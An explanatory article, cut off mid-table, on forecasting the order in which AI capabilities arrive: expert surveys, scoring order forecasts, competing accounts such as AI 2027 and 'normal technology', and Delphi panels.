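# Forecasting the Order in Which AI Capabilities Arrive

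## What it means to forecast an order

Forecasting the order in which artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities arrive is a branch of technology forecasting. Most AI forecasts are about dates, such as the year in which a machine will drive a truck as well as a trucker or do any job a person can do. An order forecast is about which of two or more abilities will come first. Forecasters use much the same tools for both, including expert surveys, prediction markets, trend lines and written scenarios. But a forecaster can be good at predicting dates and bad at predicting order, or vice versa.

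In 2016 a large group of researchers got the order of two AI capabilities badly wrong. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and asked when AI would manage various tasks. The tasks included folding laundry and the Putnam competition, a six-hour mathematics exam for North American undergraduates on which the median score in 2025 was 2 out of 120. Respondents gave AI an even chance of folding laundry within 5.6 years, or by about 2022, and of matching the best human Putnam entrants within 33.8 years, or by about 2050.

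The mathematics came first. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reported that a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition, where the best human scored 90. A month later, the startup Axiom ran its theorem prover on the 2025 exam and got complete proofs for all 12 problems, according to its *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The best student that year scored 110, according to *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) from the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest. Two more systems have since solved all 12 problems, including the one described in *LEAP* (2026).

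Robots still have not quite met the 2016 survey's bar for laundry, which was folding "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a French robot that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate, but it folded only towels and managed 68% of a human worker's output.

### Milestones, pace and path

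A *capability milestone* is a stated task that an AI system either can or cannot do by a given date. An *order forecast* is a claim about which of two or more milestones comes first. *Pace* is how fast milestones arrive overall, whatever their order. If every milestone in the 2016 survey had arrived in half the forecast time, the respondents would have been wrong about pace but right about every order. A *path* is an account of the sequence and its causes. The survey's dates imply an order but not a path, because the milestone questions did not ask respondents why laundry should be easier than the Putnam. People who expect quite different paths can agree on an order, so a correct order forecast is weaker support for a path than it first appears.

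The laundry case also shows *jaggedness*, the uneven ability of a system that does well at some tasks people find hard and poorly at some they find easy.

Every milestone needs *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened, and these can matter as much as the technology. A Japanese company launched Laundroid, a $16,000 laundry-folding machine, and filed for bankruptcy in 2019, according to 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026). Under a loose rule ("a company has launched a machine that folds clothes"), laundry folding came years before the Putnam milestone, as the researchers predicted, but they had the order wrong under the survey's own wording.

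A strict rule can also change where the Putnam falls in the order. Axiom's prover finished 8 of its 12 proofs before the exam ended, worth 80 points at ten points each, well short of the best student's 110. A forecaster who required exam conditions would not count that run, though one who cared only about the proofs would.

周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that the American startup Sunday put its robot Memo into 20 homes in the autumn of 2026, where it folded 1,860 items over 121 sessions and ran without remote control for 99.8% of the task time. These impressive figures measure autonomy, so they don't directly show whether robots have reached the 2016 milestone, which concerns quality and speed. 凤凰网科技 noted that in August 2026 some home robots still took several minutes per garment and could fail on unfamiliar types of clothing.

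The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe that directly. When Levermore (2023) checked the survey's forecasts, he counted a milestone only if someone had publicly achieved it, and he conceded that this probably undercounts feasible milestones. He marked both laundry and the Putnam as unmet in February 2023.

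### When a capability exists, when people use it, when it matters

Even with tight criteria, "arrives" can mean several things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, separates three stages. A capability *exists* when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. It reaches *deployment* when it becomes part of widely used products or workflows. *Societal transformation* begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

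The gaps between the stages vary widely. American factories saw sector-wide productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they first adopted it, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. So the same technologies can arrive in three different orders, depending on which stage counts as arrival. The years in this table are invented, but the lags have ordinary causes.

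| Technology | Exists | In wide use | Changes society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-design system | year 1 | year 9 | year 14 |
| Coding agent | year 2 | year 3 | year 12 |
| Warehouse robot | year 4 | year 6 | year 8 |

The drug-design system is built first, but its drugs must then go through clinical trials. The coding agent spreads over the internet within months, but firms take years to reorganise around it, much as factories did with electric motors. The robot is built last, but it affects a warehouse's payroll as soon as it is installed. Three forecasters could each name a different technology as the first to arrive and all be right, if one means the first to exist, another the first to spread, and the third the first to have an economic effect.

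Sarma and colleagues make the same point about dates. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. AGI here means, roughly, a system that can do most economically valuable work at a human level. The first stage is also hard to observe, because companies do not announce everything they build, so outsiders can see only the order in which capabilities are disclosed.

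### Why planners care about order

Planners can often tolerate a wrong date, but a wrong order is sometimes much worse. Suppose that AI tools for repairing software flaws arrive in year 3 and AI tools for exploiting them arrive in year 5, giving defenders a two-year head start. If everything happens twice as fast, defenders still have a one-year head start. But if the exploitation tools arrive in year 3 and the repair tools in year 5, defenders are exposed for two years.

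Sarma and colleagues want governments to watch, among other things, the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity and whether safeguards in biology still work as capabilities develop. They argue that security measures should respond when a dangerous capability exists, because it can do harm before anyone deploys it widely, while labour and education policy can wait for observed economic effects.

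AI companies have already acted on a belief about the order in which capabilities might arrive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that tie stricter precautions to specific dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, rather than to general intelligence. This makes sense if those abilities could come first, because a single threshold at general intelligence would be enough if it were sure to arrive before them.

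### Two medians do not fix an order

Surveys usually report a *median forecast*, the year by which a forecaster or group thinks the event has an even chance of happening. Sorting these medians is an unreliable way to forecast the order of events when the dates are close.

Suppose milestone A has a median arrival time of 4 years from now and milestone B has a median of 6. Suppose also that each waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This shape is reasonable because waiting times cannot be negative and are sometimes very long. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8 for both, A has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 1.8 and 8.9 years from now.

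How likely is A to come first? A comes first when the logarithm of B's time minus the logarithm of A's time is above zero. That difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is ln(6/4), about 0.405, and its standard deviation depends on the correlation ρ between the two logarithms:

P(A first) = Φ( 0.405 / (0.8 × √(2(1 − ρ))) )

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the milestones are independent, ρ is 0, the standard deviation is 1.13, and A comes first with probability 0.64.

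Now suppose that the two milestones share a common pace, perhaps because both depend on the same chips, money and general methods, so that a slow decade for one is a slow decade for the other. If ρ is 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.36, and the probability that A comes first rises to about 0.87. The forecaster is just as unsure as before about when each milestone will come, but much surer about which will come first.

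A stranger dependence between the two dates can make A much less likely to come first. Suppose that in a fifth of possible futures A arrives within about two years while B takes nearly twelve or longer, and that in all the others B arrives slightly before A. This is possible without changing either distribution, and A then comes first with probability 0.20, despite its earlier median. No one would seriously propose this case, but it shows how little the two medians alone determine the order.

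So an order forecast needs beliefs about how the two dates move together, and survey researchers seldom ask about them. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about each milestone's date separately and put each milestone to a random subset of respondents, 30 for laundry and 45 for the Putnam. Researchers could easily ask which of two milestones will come first. They could also ask people to suppose that A will take 8 years instead of 4, and then to give a new median for B. Someone who treats the two dates as independent should leave B at 6 years, while someone with a correlation of 0.9 in mind should move it to about 11.

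Joint beliefs matter less when the dates are far apart, as in the laundry forecast. The typical answers that Levermore tabulates give laundry a 90% chance by year 10 and the Putnam only a 10% chance by year 15. The Putnam can come first only if AI has matched the best entrants by year 10 or laundry is still unsolved then. Each has at most a 10% chance, so these answers imply at least an 80% chance that laundry comes first, however the two dates are linked. The answers come from two different subsets of people, so perhaps no actual respondent was this confident. Even so, the researchers' mistake was much worse than an unlucky call on a close pair.

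### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For two forecasts:

- 80% for an event that happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 30% for an event that does not: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The score is the average, 0.065. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

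When forecasts concern dates, the Brier score mixes errors of pace with errors of order. Levermore gave the 2016 experts a score of 0.21 on their milestones as of early 2023, then recalculated it as if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long. The score worsened to 0.27, although the order of the milestones was unchanged. When he instead shuffled the experts' dates at random among the milestones, which changed the order but kept the same set of dates, the score worsened to 0.31. He shuffled only once, so the 0.31 is rough.

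To score order alone, one can count *concordant pairs*, pairs of milestones that arrived in the order forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects A, then B, then C:

- The milestones in fact arrive as A, C, B.
- A–B and A–C are concordant and B–C is not, so the share is 2 out of 3.

Random guessing puts half of the pairs in the right order on average. The share of correctly ordered pairs doesn't measure how accurate the dates are, so a forecaster who dates every capability twenty years too late can still score 100%.

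Many AI milestones have not happened yet, but a pair can be scored as soon as one of the two arrives. If A has arrived and B has not, B can only come later, so a forecaster who put A first gets a concordant pair and one who put B first gets a miss. Laundry and the Putnam are such a pair. The forecast that laundry would come first stays wrong under the survey's wording, even if robots fold shirts well in 2027, unless someone argues successfully that laundry was already feasible before November 2025.

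If neither milestone has arrived, the pair should stay out of the count, because scoring it would mean guessing. But every pair counted then includes at least one milestone that has already arrived, so the share gives no information about the order of those still to come, which may well be the ones a planner most wants to know about.

The share of concordant pairs has two further weaknesses. First, the pairs are not independent evidence. The 2016 survey's 32 milestones make 496 pairs, and one misplaced milestone can put as many as 31 of them in the wrong order. Second, the share doesn't reflect how confident the forecaster was. Asking for a probability on the order and applying the Brier score to it fixes this. In the example above, if B comes before A, a forecaster who gave A a 0.64 chance of coming first gets a penalty of 0.41, and one who gave 0.87 gets a penalty of 0.76.

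### Deep uncertainty

This arithmetic assumes that somebody can supply the probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities can be measured, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A business that knows the odds across many ventures can budget for its losses as it does for rent, but it cannot do so for a one-off event with no known odds.

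*Deep uncertainty* is a state in which experts agree neither on the right model nor on the probabilities. In *Shaping the next one hundred years*, a standard work on the subject in long-term policy analysis, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) look for strategies that work across many plausible futures, so that planners don't have to bet on one.

A forecast can have a wide error bar without involving deep uncertainty. Milestone A's central 80% range runs from about 1.4 to 11 years, but everyone who accepts the lognormal model and the correlation will calculate the same odds that A arrives before B.

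Three experts might give different probabilities that A arrives before B. The first thinks both capabilities depend on a common pace of progress and says 0.87. The second thinks they belong to unrelated fields and says 0.64. The third thinks nobody can build A without first building B, so rejects the two medians and says 0. Their average is 0.50, which none of them believes. Someone who knew nothing about the question would also say 0.50, but these three have definite and incompatible views about how AI develops. Wider error bars around 0.50 would not describe their disagreement any better.

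Something similar seems to hold for AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, even when they share definitions.

Agreement among forecasters is also weak evidence that an order is right. In the laundry forecast, the predicted order had a probability of at least 80% for any correlation between the two dates, so assuming a different correlation would not have fixed the forecast. The error was in the dates themselves, which came from a shared view of which tasks are hard for machines.

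## Four accounts of the path AI will take

The 2016 survey collected dates but not reasons. Forecasters have since argued about the reasons in public, and most of their arguments fit one of four accounts. Some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research first and everything else soon afterwards. Others expect it to automate a large share of ordinary jobs first. A third group thinks the order will depend on adoption, whatever the laboratories build. A fourth thinks present methods lack something important.

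### AI research first, then everything else

The most detailed account is AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding, then AI research, and then uses its automated researchers to automate everything else. Some company leaders expect something similar. Sarma and colleagues note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described a loop in which models that are good at coding and research build the next generation.

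Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) argue in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that coding would come first because examples of code are plentiful and code is easy to check by running tests. Checking whether a piece of research matters to its field takes longer. OpenBrain also has a motive to automate coding early, because a company that automates its own research pulls ahead of its rivals.

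Kokotajlo had another reason for expecting all this soon, Lifland recalls in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Models in 2024 already did well at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to carry a task through many steps while noticing mistakes and changing approach. Companies had barely begun to train for it, so Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough.

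The stages run as follows. The last column shows how fast OpenBrain makes progress on algorithms, as a multiple of how fast people would make it without AI. The first two figures come from the scenario and the others from *Takeoff Forecast*.

| Date in the scenario | Stage | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI agents quickly solve well-specified coding problems | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | AI nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments, but is a below-average judge of which ones to run | 3 |
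| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: does the best human researcher's whole job in the same way | 25 |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researchers | 250 |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |
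| 2028 | AI spreads through the wider economy and builds robot factories | |

In AI 2027, some jobs disappear before the economy as a whole changes in 2028. The market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026, and OpenBrain releases a cheap AI remote worker in July 2027. By the end of 2028, the new factories are making a million robots a month.

In the forecast behind these dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people alone, on fixed hardware, would need to get from one milestone to the next, and divide by the speed-up from AI. Their median for the step from coder to researcher is about four years of unaided work, which would take ten months at the coder's fivefold speed and two months at the researcher's 25-fold speed. A simulation in which the speed rises gradually gives about four months. They put the next two steps at 19 and 95 years of unaided work, which shrink to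 four or five months each. A superhuman coder speeds up coding perhaps a hundredfold but research overall only fivefold, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose them.

Even if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

Much of the order is true by definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a superhuman coder can't arrive after a superhuman researcher, because coding is part of AI research. The later milestones include the earlier ones in much the same way, so a forecaster could put them in the right order without knowing anything about AI. The claims that could turn out false are that AI takes over research before it takes over most ordinary jobs, that mass-produced robots come after superintelligence, and that the gaps between milestones last months. Alexander adds another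 in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which is that people will be frightened by AI hacking before they are frightened by AI bioterrorism.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the step from coder to researcher is the weakest in the scenario. They give a 15% chance that there is no gap between the two, a 55% chance that better training environments would close it, and a 30% chance that closing it is a scientific problem that needs new methods. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* criticizes the scenario for never listing the activities that make up AI research, so a reader can't tell which abilities this step requires.

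This link is also the easiest part of the account to test. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it 90% likely that the step takes less than a year, and four forecasters at FutureSearch think it 90% likely that it takes less than about two. If an AI company stops needing human programmers but still needs human researchers three years later, that would be strong evidence against the account.

Proponents of this account have kept the order but changed their dates, partly because they judge that events have moved at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace, by AI Futures Project's estimate. In his early 2026 interview, Lifland gave medians of 2032 for automated coding and about 2035 for AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those medians are about three years apart, but his median for the gap itself was only 1.25 years, because medians of long-tailed distributions don't subtract neatly. Lifland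 also links the timing of the steps, which surveys seldom ask about. He reasons that if coding is automated soon, capability must need less computing power and fewer new algorithms than people feared, so the later steps should be quick too.

### Ordinary jobs before research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to automate other work before it automates science. In 2025, when both worked at the research institute Epoch AI, they argued against the idea that AI would "first automate science, then automate everything else". That year they left with their colleague Tamay Besiroglu, who shares their view, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work. Their argument, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, has three parts.

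The first account concerns skills. Erdil and Barnett examined 14 tasks that an American survey of occupations lists for medical scientists. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, but for only one of the five most important, standardising drug doses and similar procedures. The other four include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of these tasks, it will already have taken over a broad range of more routine jobs.

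The argument works well for medicine but is weak for AI. AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples and do nearly all their work on a computer, so the list is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, where the research that matters is AI research.

Their second argument does bear on it. Research needs experiments as well as thought, and AI experiments need chips. If thought is a poor substitute for experiments, adding millions of AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips soon stops helping. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when one input can't easily replace another. With equal weights on research labour L and computing power K, a standard formula for output is:

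output = (½Lʳ + ½Kʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

If L and K both start at 1, output starts at 1. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so as L grows without limit and K stays at 1, the term in L vanishes and output approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Erdil and Barnett take a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, which puts the ceiling at about 5. Even infinitely many AI researchers would then make research only about five times as fast.

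The result is very sensitive to σ. Under the same formula, the 25-fold speed-up that *AI 2027* gives its superhuman researcher requires a σ of about 0.82, and a 2,000-fold speed-up requires about 0.92. If σ is 1 or more, the speed-up has no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett concede that they know of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they base their 0.7 on an analogy with factories. They also concede that a runaway loop would be about as likely as not if thought were the only input.

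Lifland told AXRP that a fast explosion would probably come from *research taste*, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Better taste gets more out of each chip, but the formula above, with its fixed K, leaves out this effect. The maximum size of the effect is another number nobody has measured well.

Erdil and Barnett's third argument is that AI companies will earn most by selling AI to do ordinary work. By their figures, research and development has supplied only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and employers spend roughly 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. This supports a forecast about deployment, but it doesn't show which ability will exist first inside a laboratory, where a company may value its own faster research far above its market price.

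This account predicts waves of job automation that everyone can see, then fully automated research, then very fast growth in science and the economy. It would fail if an AI company could do without its human researchers while AI still couldn't do most office jobs. If AI could do those jobs but employers hadn't adopted it yet, we wouldn't learn which ability came first.

### Moravec's paradox

Physical skills come late on this account. The usual reason given is Moravec's paradox, the idea the roboticist Hans Moravec put forward in the 1980s that what people find hard tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with outlining every cat in a photograph, which they learned to do as well as people only in the 2010s. The robotics company Physical Intelligence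 gives the newer example that language models can solve olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal level but can't write the answer down with a pencil.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Seeing, walking and grasping feel easy because natural selection has worked on them for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it badly, and a machine needs less to match them. The explanation fits laundry and the Putnam well, and it was nearly three decades old when researchers predicted the wrong order for the two in 2016.

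Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter, which takes a different view of AI's path, published a reply that calls the aphorism "neither true nor useful" as a guide for forecasters. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the aphorism, which mostly describes what AI researchers find worth working on.

For example, if tasks were divided equally among four groups, by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, the two kinds of difficulty would be unrelated. But researchers might ignore tasks that are easy for both because they are dull, and tasks that are hard for both because they are hopeless. The tasks they still discussed would all fit the paradox, because each would be easy for one and hard for the other.

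The objection seems right about prediction. A forecaster can't tell from a task's difficulty for people whether machines will soon do it, without also knowing how evolution shaped the skill and how much training data exists. Kokotajlo and Lifland even use the paradox to argue in the opposite direction, that the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher, since people are so bad at guessing which skills are hard.

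### Normal technology

The next account takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread at the speed of people and institutions, and they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In this account, a sudden advance in methods doesn't speed up the later steps, in which developers turn a method into a product, users adopt it, and organisations rearrange their work around it.

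Narayanan and Kapoor's account centers on reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. To succeed 99 times in 100, it needs to get 99.99% of steps right. These figures are a worst case because they assume that nobody catches a mistake. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes does better, and Lifland expects that skill to improve with training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each field to need its own evidence that the system is safe, which takes time to gather however good the system is.

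This account is about the order in which AI's effects will arrive. AI should matter first where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as in drafting text or writing code that tests can check. It should matter last where mistakes do serious harm, as in medicine or driving, even if the ability appeared early.

Sarma and colleagues collect evidence for this view. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Economists who tracked Danish workers found that AI had almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024.

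Some of this is now out of date. AI Futures Project reports that a later METR study found programmers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected the most from AI were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times, though the earlier METR trial is a good reason to doubt such estimates. Still, the trend is clearly towards faster coding, a field where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect early gains.

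If hospitals, courts or power companies handed most of their work to AI within two or three years of the first system able to do it, that would count against the view that change will be gradual. Slow adoption is much weaker evidence for that view, since electricity was also slow to pay off, and a revolutionary technology can look like a disappointing one in its early years. People who expect rapid change reply that the comparison with electricity fails once AI can work out for itself how to fit into an organisation, which no electric motor could do. Today's adoption figures can't settle that argument, because it is about systems far better than today's.

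### Missing ideas

On the last account, current methods will stall on some abilities until somebody finds new methods. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that language models can't reach human-level intelligence by predicting one word after another, because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns by watching. It predicts an abstract summary of what will happen instead of generating the next word or every pixel of the next video frame, and it ignores details that nobody could foresee. In 2024, as Sarma and colleagues record, he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade" and could take much longer.

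Others stress learning on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that people are useful at work largely because they pick up context and learn from their failures over months, while a language model mostly starts afresh each session. Patel thought instructions in a prompt were a poor substitute for practice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of building ever larger models, moved towards this account. In November 2025 Sutskever said that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research, and estimated that systems able to learn as well as people were 5 to 20 years away.

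The predicted order starts with language, followed by mathematics and code, all of which have already arrived. The ability to learn an unfamiliar job or handle the physical world comes later, after an unknown length of time, however well AI codes.

The unevenness of present systems fits this account. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems were strong at expert-level science questions but prone to miscount objects in a picture, misjudge physical space and get stuck after a simple mistake in a long task. But weaknesses of this kind often disappear. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that memorising patterns wouldn't solve them. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on a harder second version, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70%. They add that nobody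 is sure whether this shows abstract reasoning or clever handling of one puzzle format.

This account is closer to *AI 2027* than it looks, because *AI 2027* doesn't assume that present methods are enough. In the scenario, OpenBrain's superhuman coder depends on two breakthroughs: a form of memory that lets a model think without writing its thoughts down as text, and a better way to learn from its own long efforts. An earlier model in the story already updates itself every day. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 30% chance that the step from coder to researcher needs new science. They estimate that people would take about five years to find it, or one year at a superhuman coder's fivefold speed.

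The two sides differ mainly about who will find the missing ideas, and how fast. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of this account, in which current systems can't invent the designs that would replace them because that takes creative leaps they don't make reliably. If so, faster coding would help human researchers test their ideas but wouldn't supply new ones.

If a system built from today's ingredients (a language model further trained by trial and error) took on an unfamiliar job and improved at it over six months as a new employee would, that should count heavily against the account. But its defenders and critics would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new idea, because the designers of almost any successful system can call some part of it new.

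### Where the accounts part

Four questions separate the accounts.

| | Do skills rise together? | Do benchmark gains become useful work? | Does automated research speed up the rest? | Does AI need new ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research first | Roughly, once AI can build training for its weak skills | Yes, first inside AI companies | Yes, many times over | Some, and AI helps to find them |
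| Ordinary jobs first | No, but many jobs fall before research does | Yes, a wave of jobs at a time | Only a little without more chips | Mostly it needs more computing power |
| Normal technology | No | Slowly, and at different speeds in each field | Not soon outside the laboratory | Perhaps, but adoption is the slower step |
| Missing ideas | No, some wait for new methods | Only where the missing abilities don't matter | Not until people find the ideas | Yes |

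Sarma and colleagues name three *cruxes* that divide forecasters, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. The capability crux is whether bigger versions of present systems will be enough, which is the question about new ideas. The diffusion crux is how fast capable AI would change the economy, which covers much of the question about useful work. The takeoff crux is how fast AI improves once it reaches human level on key tasks, which depends on what automated research can do.

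Their list has no separate crux for whether skills improve together, though this may matter most for forecasting order. If every skill improved in step, milestones would arrive in order of difficulty. The more unevenly skills improve, the more the order depends on details such as training data and what companies choose to work on.

The three types of forecaster in Sarma and colleagues' review do not fit all of these accounts. They put *AI 2027* among the "scaling maximalists", who think better algorithms matter little compared with more computing power. But *AI 2027*'s *Takeoff Forecast* holds training compute fixed, and all of its explosive growth comes from better algorithms. Erdil and Barnett fit none of the three types, because they rely on more computing power, reject a software explosion and still expect AI to transform the economy.

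Some of the questions are easier to settle than others. On new ideas, Sarma and colleagues would check whether models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more can handle tasks unlike anything in their training. On automated research, they would track the share of AI research that AI does, though most of that work is visible only to the companies. A rising share would not necessarily mean faster progress, because a company may need more and more automation just to maintain its current pace. They doubt that evidence that arrives gradually can settle the diffusion question.

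### Same scores, different decades

Forecasters who accept the same test results can still make forecasts that differ by decades. Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts is about 2035, while Erdil, when he and Barnett were both at Epoch AI, expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to cause substantial economic growth. Barnett expected that to take 10 to 15 years. Both Epoch forecasts come from a *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, whose poster had not checked it against the recording.

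Lifland's and Erdil's dates differ partly because Lifland forecasts when AI will gain an ability and Erdil forecasts when that ability will affect the economy. Erdil and Barnett forecast the same thing and agree that AI will automate ordinary jobs before research, but they disagree on timing because they interpret AI's uneven record differently. Erdil took AI's weakness at acting independently over long periods as a sign that this ability is much harder to achieve than the specialised skills AI already has.

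Lifland interprets measurements of the same ability very differently. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Lifland thinks the skills behind long tasks carry over from one task to another, so going from a 100-year project to a 500-year one would be easier than going from a one-minute task to a five-minute one. If so, time horizons should eventually rise steeply, and a rising time horizon means that full automation is getting close.

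Suppose three people accept that the horizon is 14 hours, roughly the figure at the time of Lifland's interview, and doubles every four months. The first thinks a model can replace human programmers once it handles a month of work, about 170 hours. That takes 3.6 doublings, or a little over a year. The second sets the threshold at a century of work, about 200,000 hours, which takes nearly 14 doublings, or under five years. The third thinks METR's software tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers, leave out most of what makes a programmer hard to replace. On this view, the horizon could grow for a decade without bringing the replacement of programmers any closer.

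The first two people disagree about the threshold, and Lifland admits that people "disagree wildly" about it. But because the trend is a steep exponential, even a large difference in the threshold moves their forecasts by only a few years. The third person accepts every score but denies that the test measures the right thing, and can differ from the others by decades.

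## Asking experts through surveys and Delphi panels

Forecasters can look at the same test results and still differ by decades, so an obvious response is to ask many of them and pool the answers. AI researchers seem the right people to ask. They know which problems were solved last year, which ones their colleagues are working on now and which ones nobody has a plan for, and little of this appears in published data. Averaging their guesses should cancel much of the error, since some will be too early and others too late.

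How much it cancels depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert's error has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average of n forecasts then has an error with variance

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If experts' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the average of 100 experts' forecasts typically has a tenth of one expert's error. If the correlation is 0.3, averaging ten experts reduces the typical error to 61% of one person's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 55%. AI researchers read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so their errors are probably correlated. Past a few dozen people, a bigger survey mostly gives a more precise estimate of what the field believes.

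If experts share a mistaken belief about which tasks are hard, like the one behind the laundry forecast, surveying more of them won't correct the predicted order. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

### How a Delphi panel works

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed for forecasting, pools expert judgment over several rounds without having the experts meet. In a committee, people tend to follow the most senior member and dislike backing down in public. Delphi is meant to let experts exchange reasons without this social pressure.

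1. The organisers send every expert the same questionnaire. Nobody on the panel knows who gave which answer.
2. The organisers send back a summary, usually the median answer and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, often with some of the reasons people gave.
3. Each expert can then revise. The organisers ask anyone who stays far from the rest to explain why.
4. The rounds continue until a stopping rule applies. Some organisers fix the number of rounds in advance, while others stop when answers barely change from one round to the next.

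A panel's answers can be stable even when its members disagree. If half the panel says 2030, the other half says 2080 and nobody changes their answer, more rounds are pointless and the organisers should report a split.

The best-known early example is the *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for RAND in 1964. They ran separate panels on six subjects, including automation, space and scientific breakthroughs, through four rounds of questionnaires. The panel on breakthroughs began by listing advances that its members thought possible within fifty years. The members then estimated when each would happen, and those whose estimates were far from the others' had to give reasons. The median dates for the advances implied an order.

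The feedback can make a panel look surer of that order than it has any reason to be. Suppose the median dates are 10 years away for milestone A and 12 for milestone B, and one dissenter says 20 for A and 8 for B. In each round the dissenter, with no new argument, moves halfway towards the median:

| | A | B | Dissenter's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 20 | 8 | B first |
| First revision | 15 | 10 | B first |
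| Second revision | 12.5 | 11 | B first |
| Third revision | 11.25 | 11.5 | A first |

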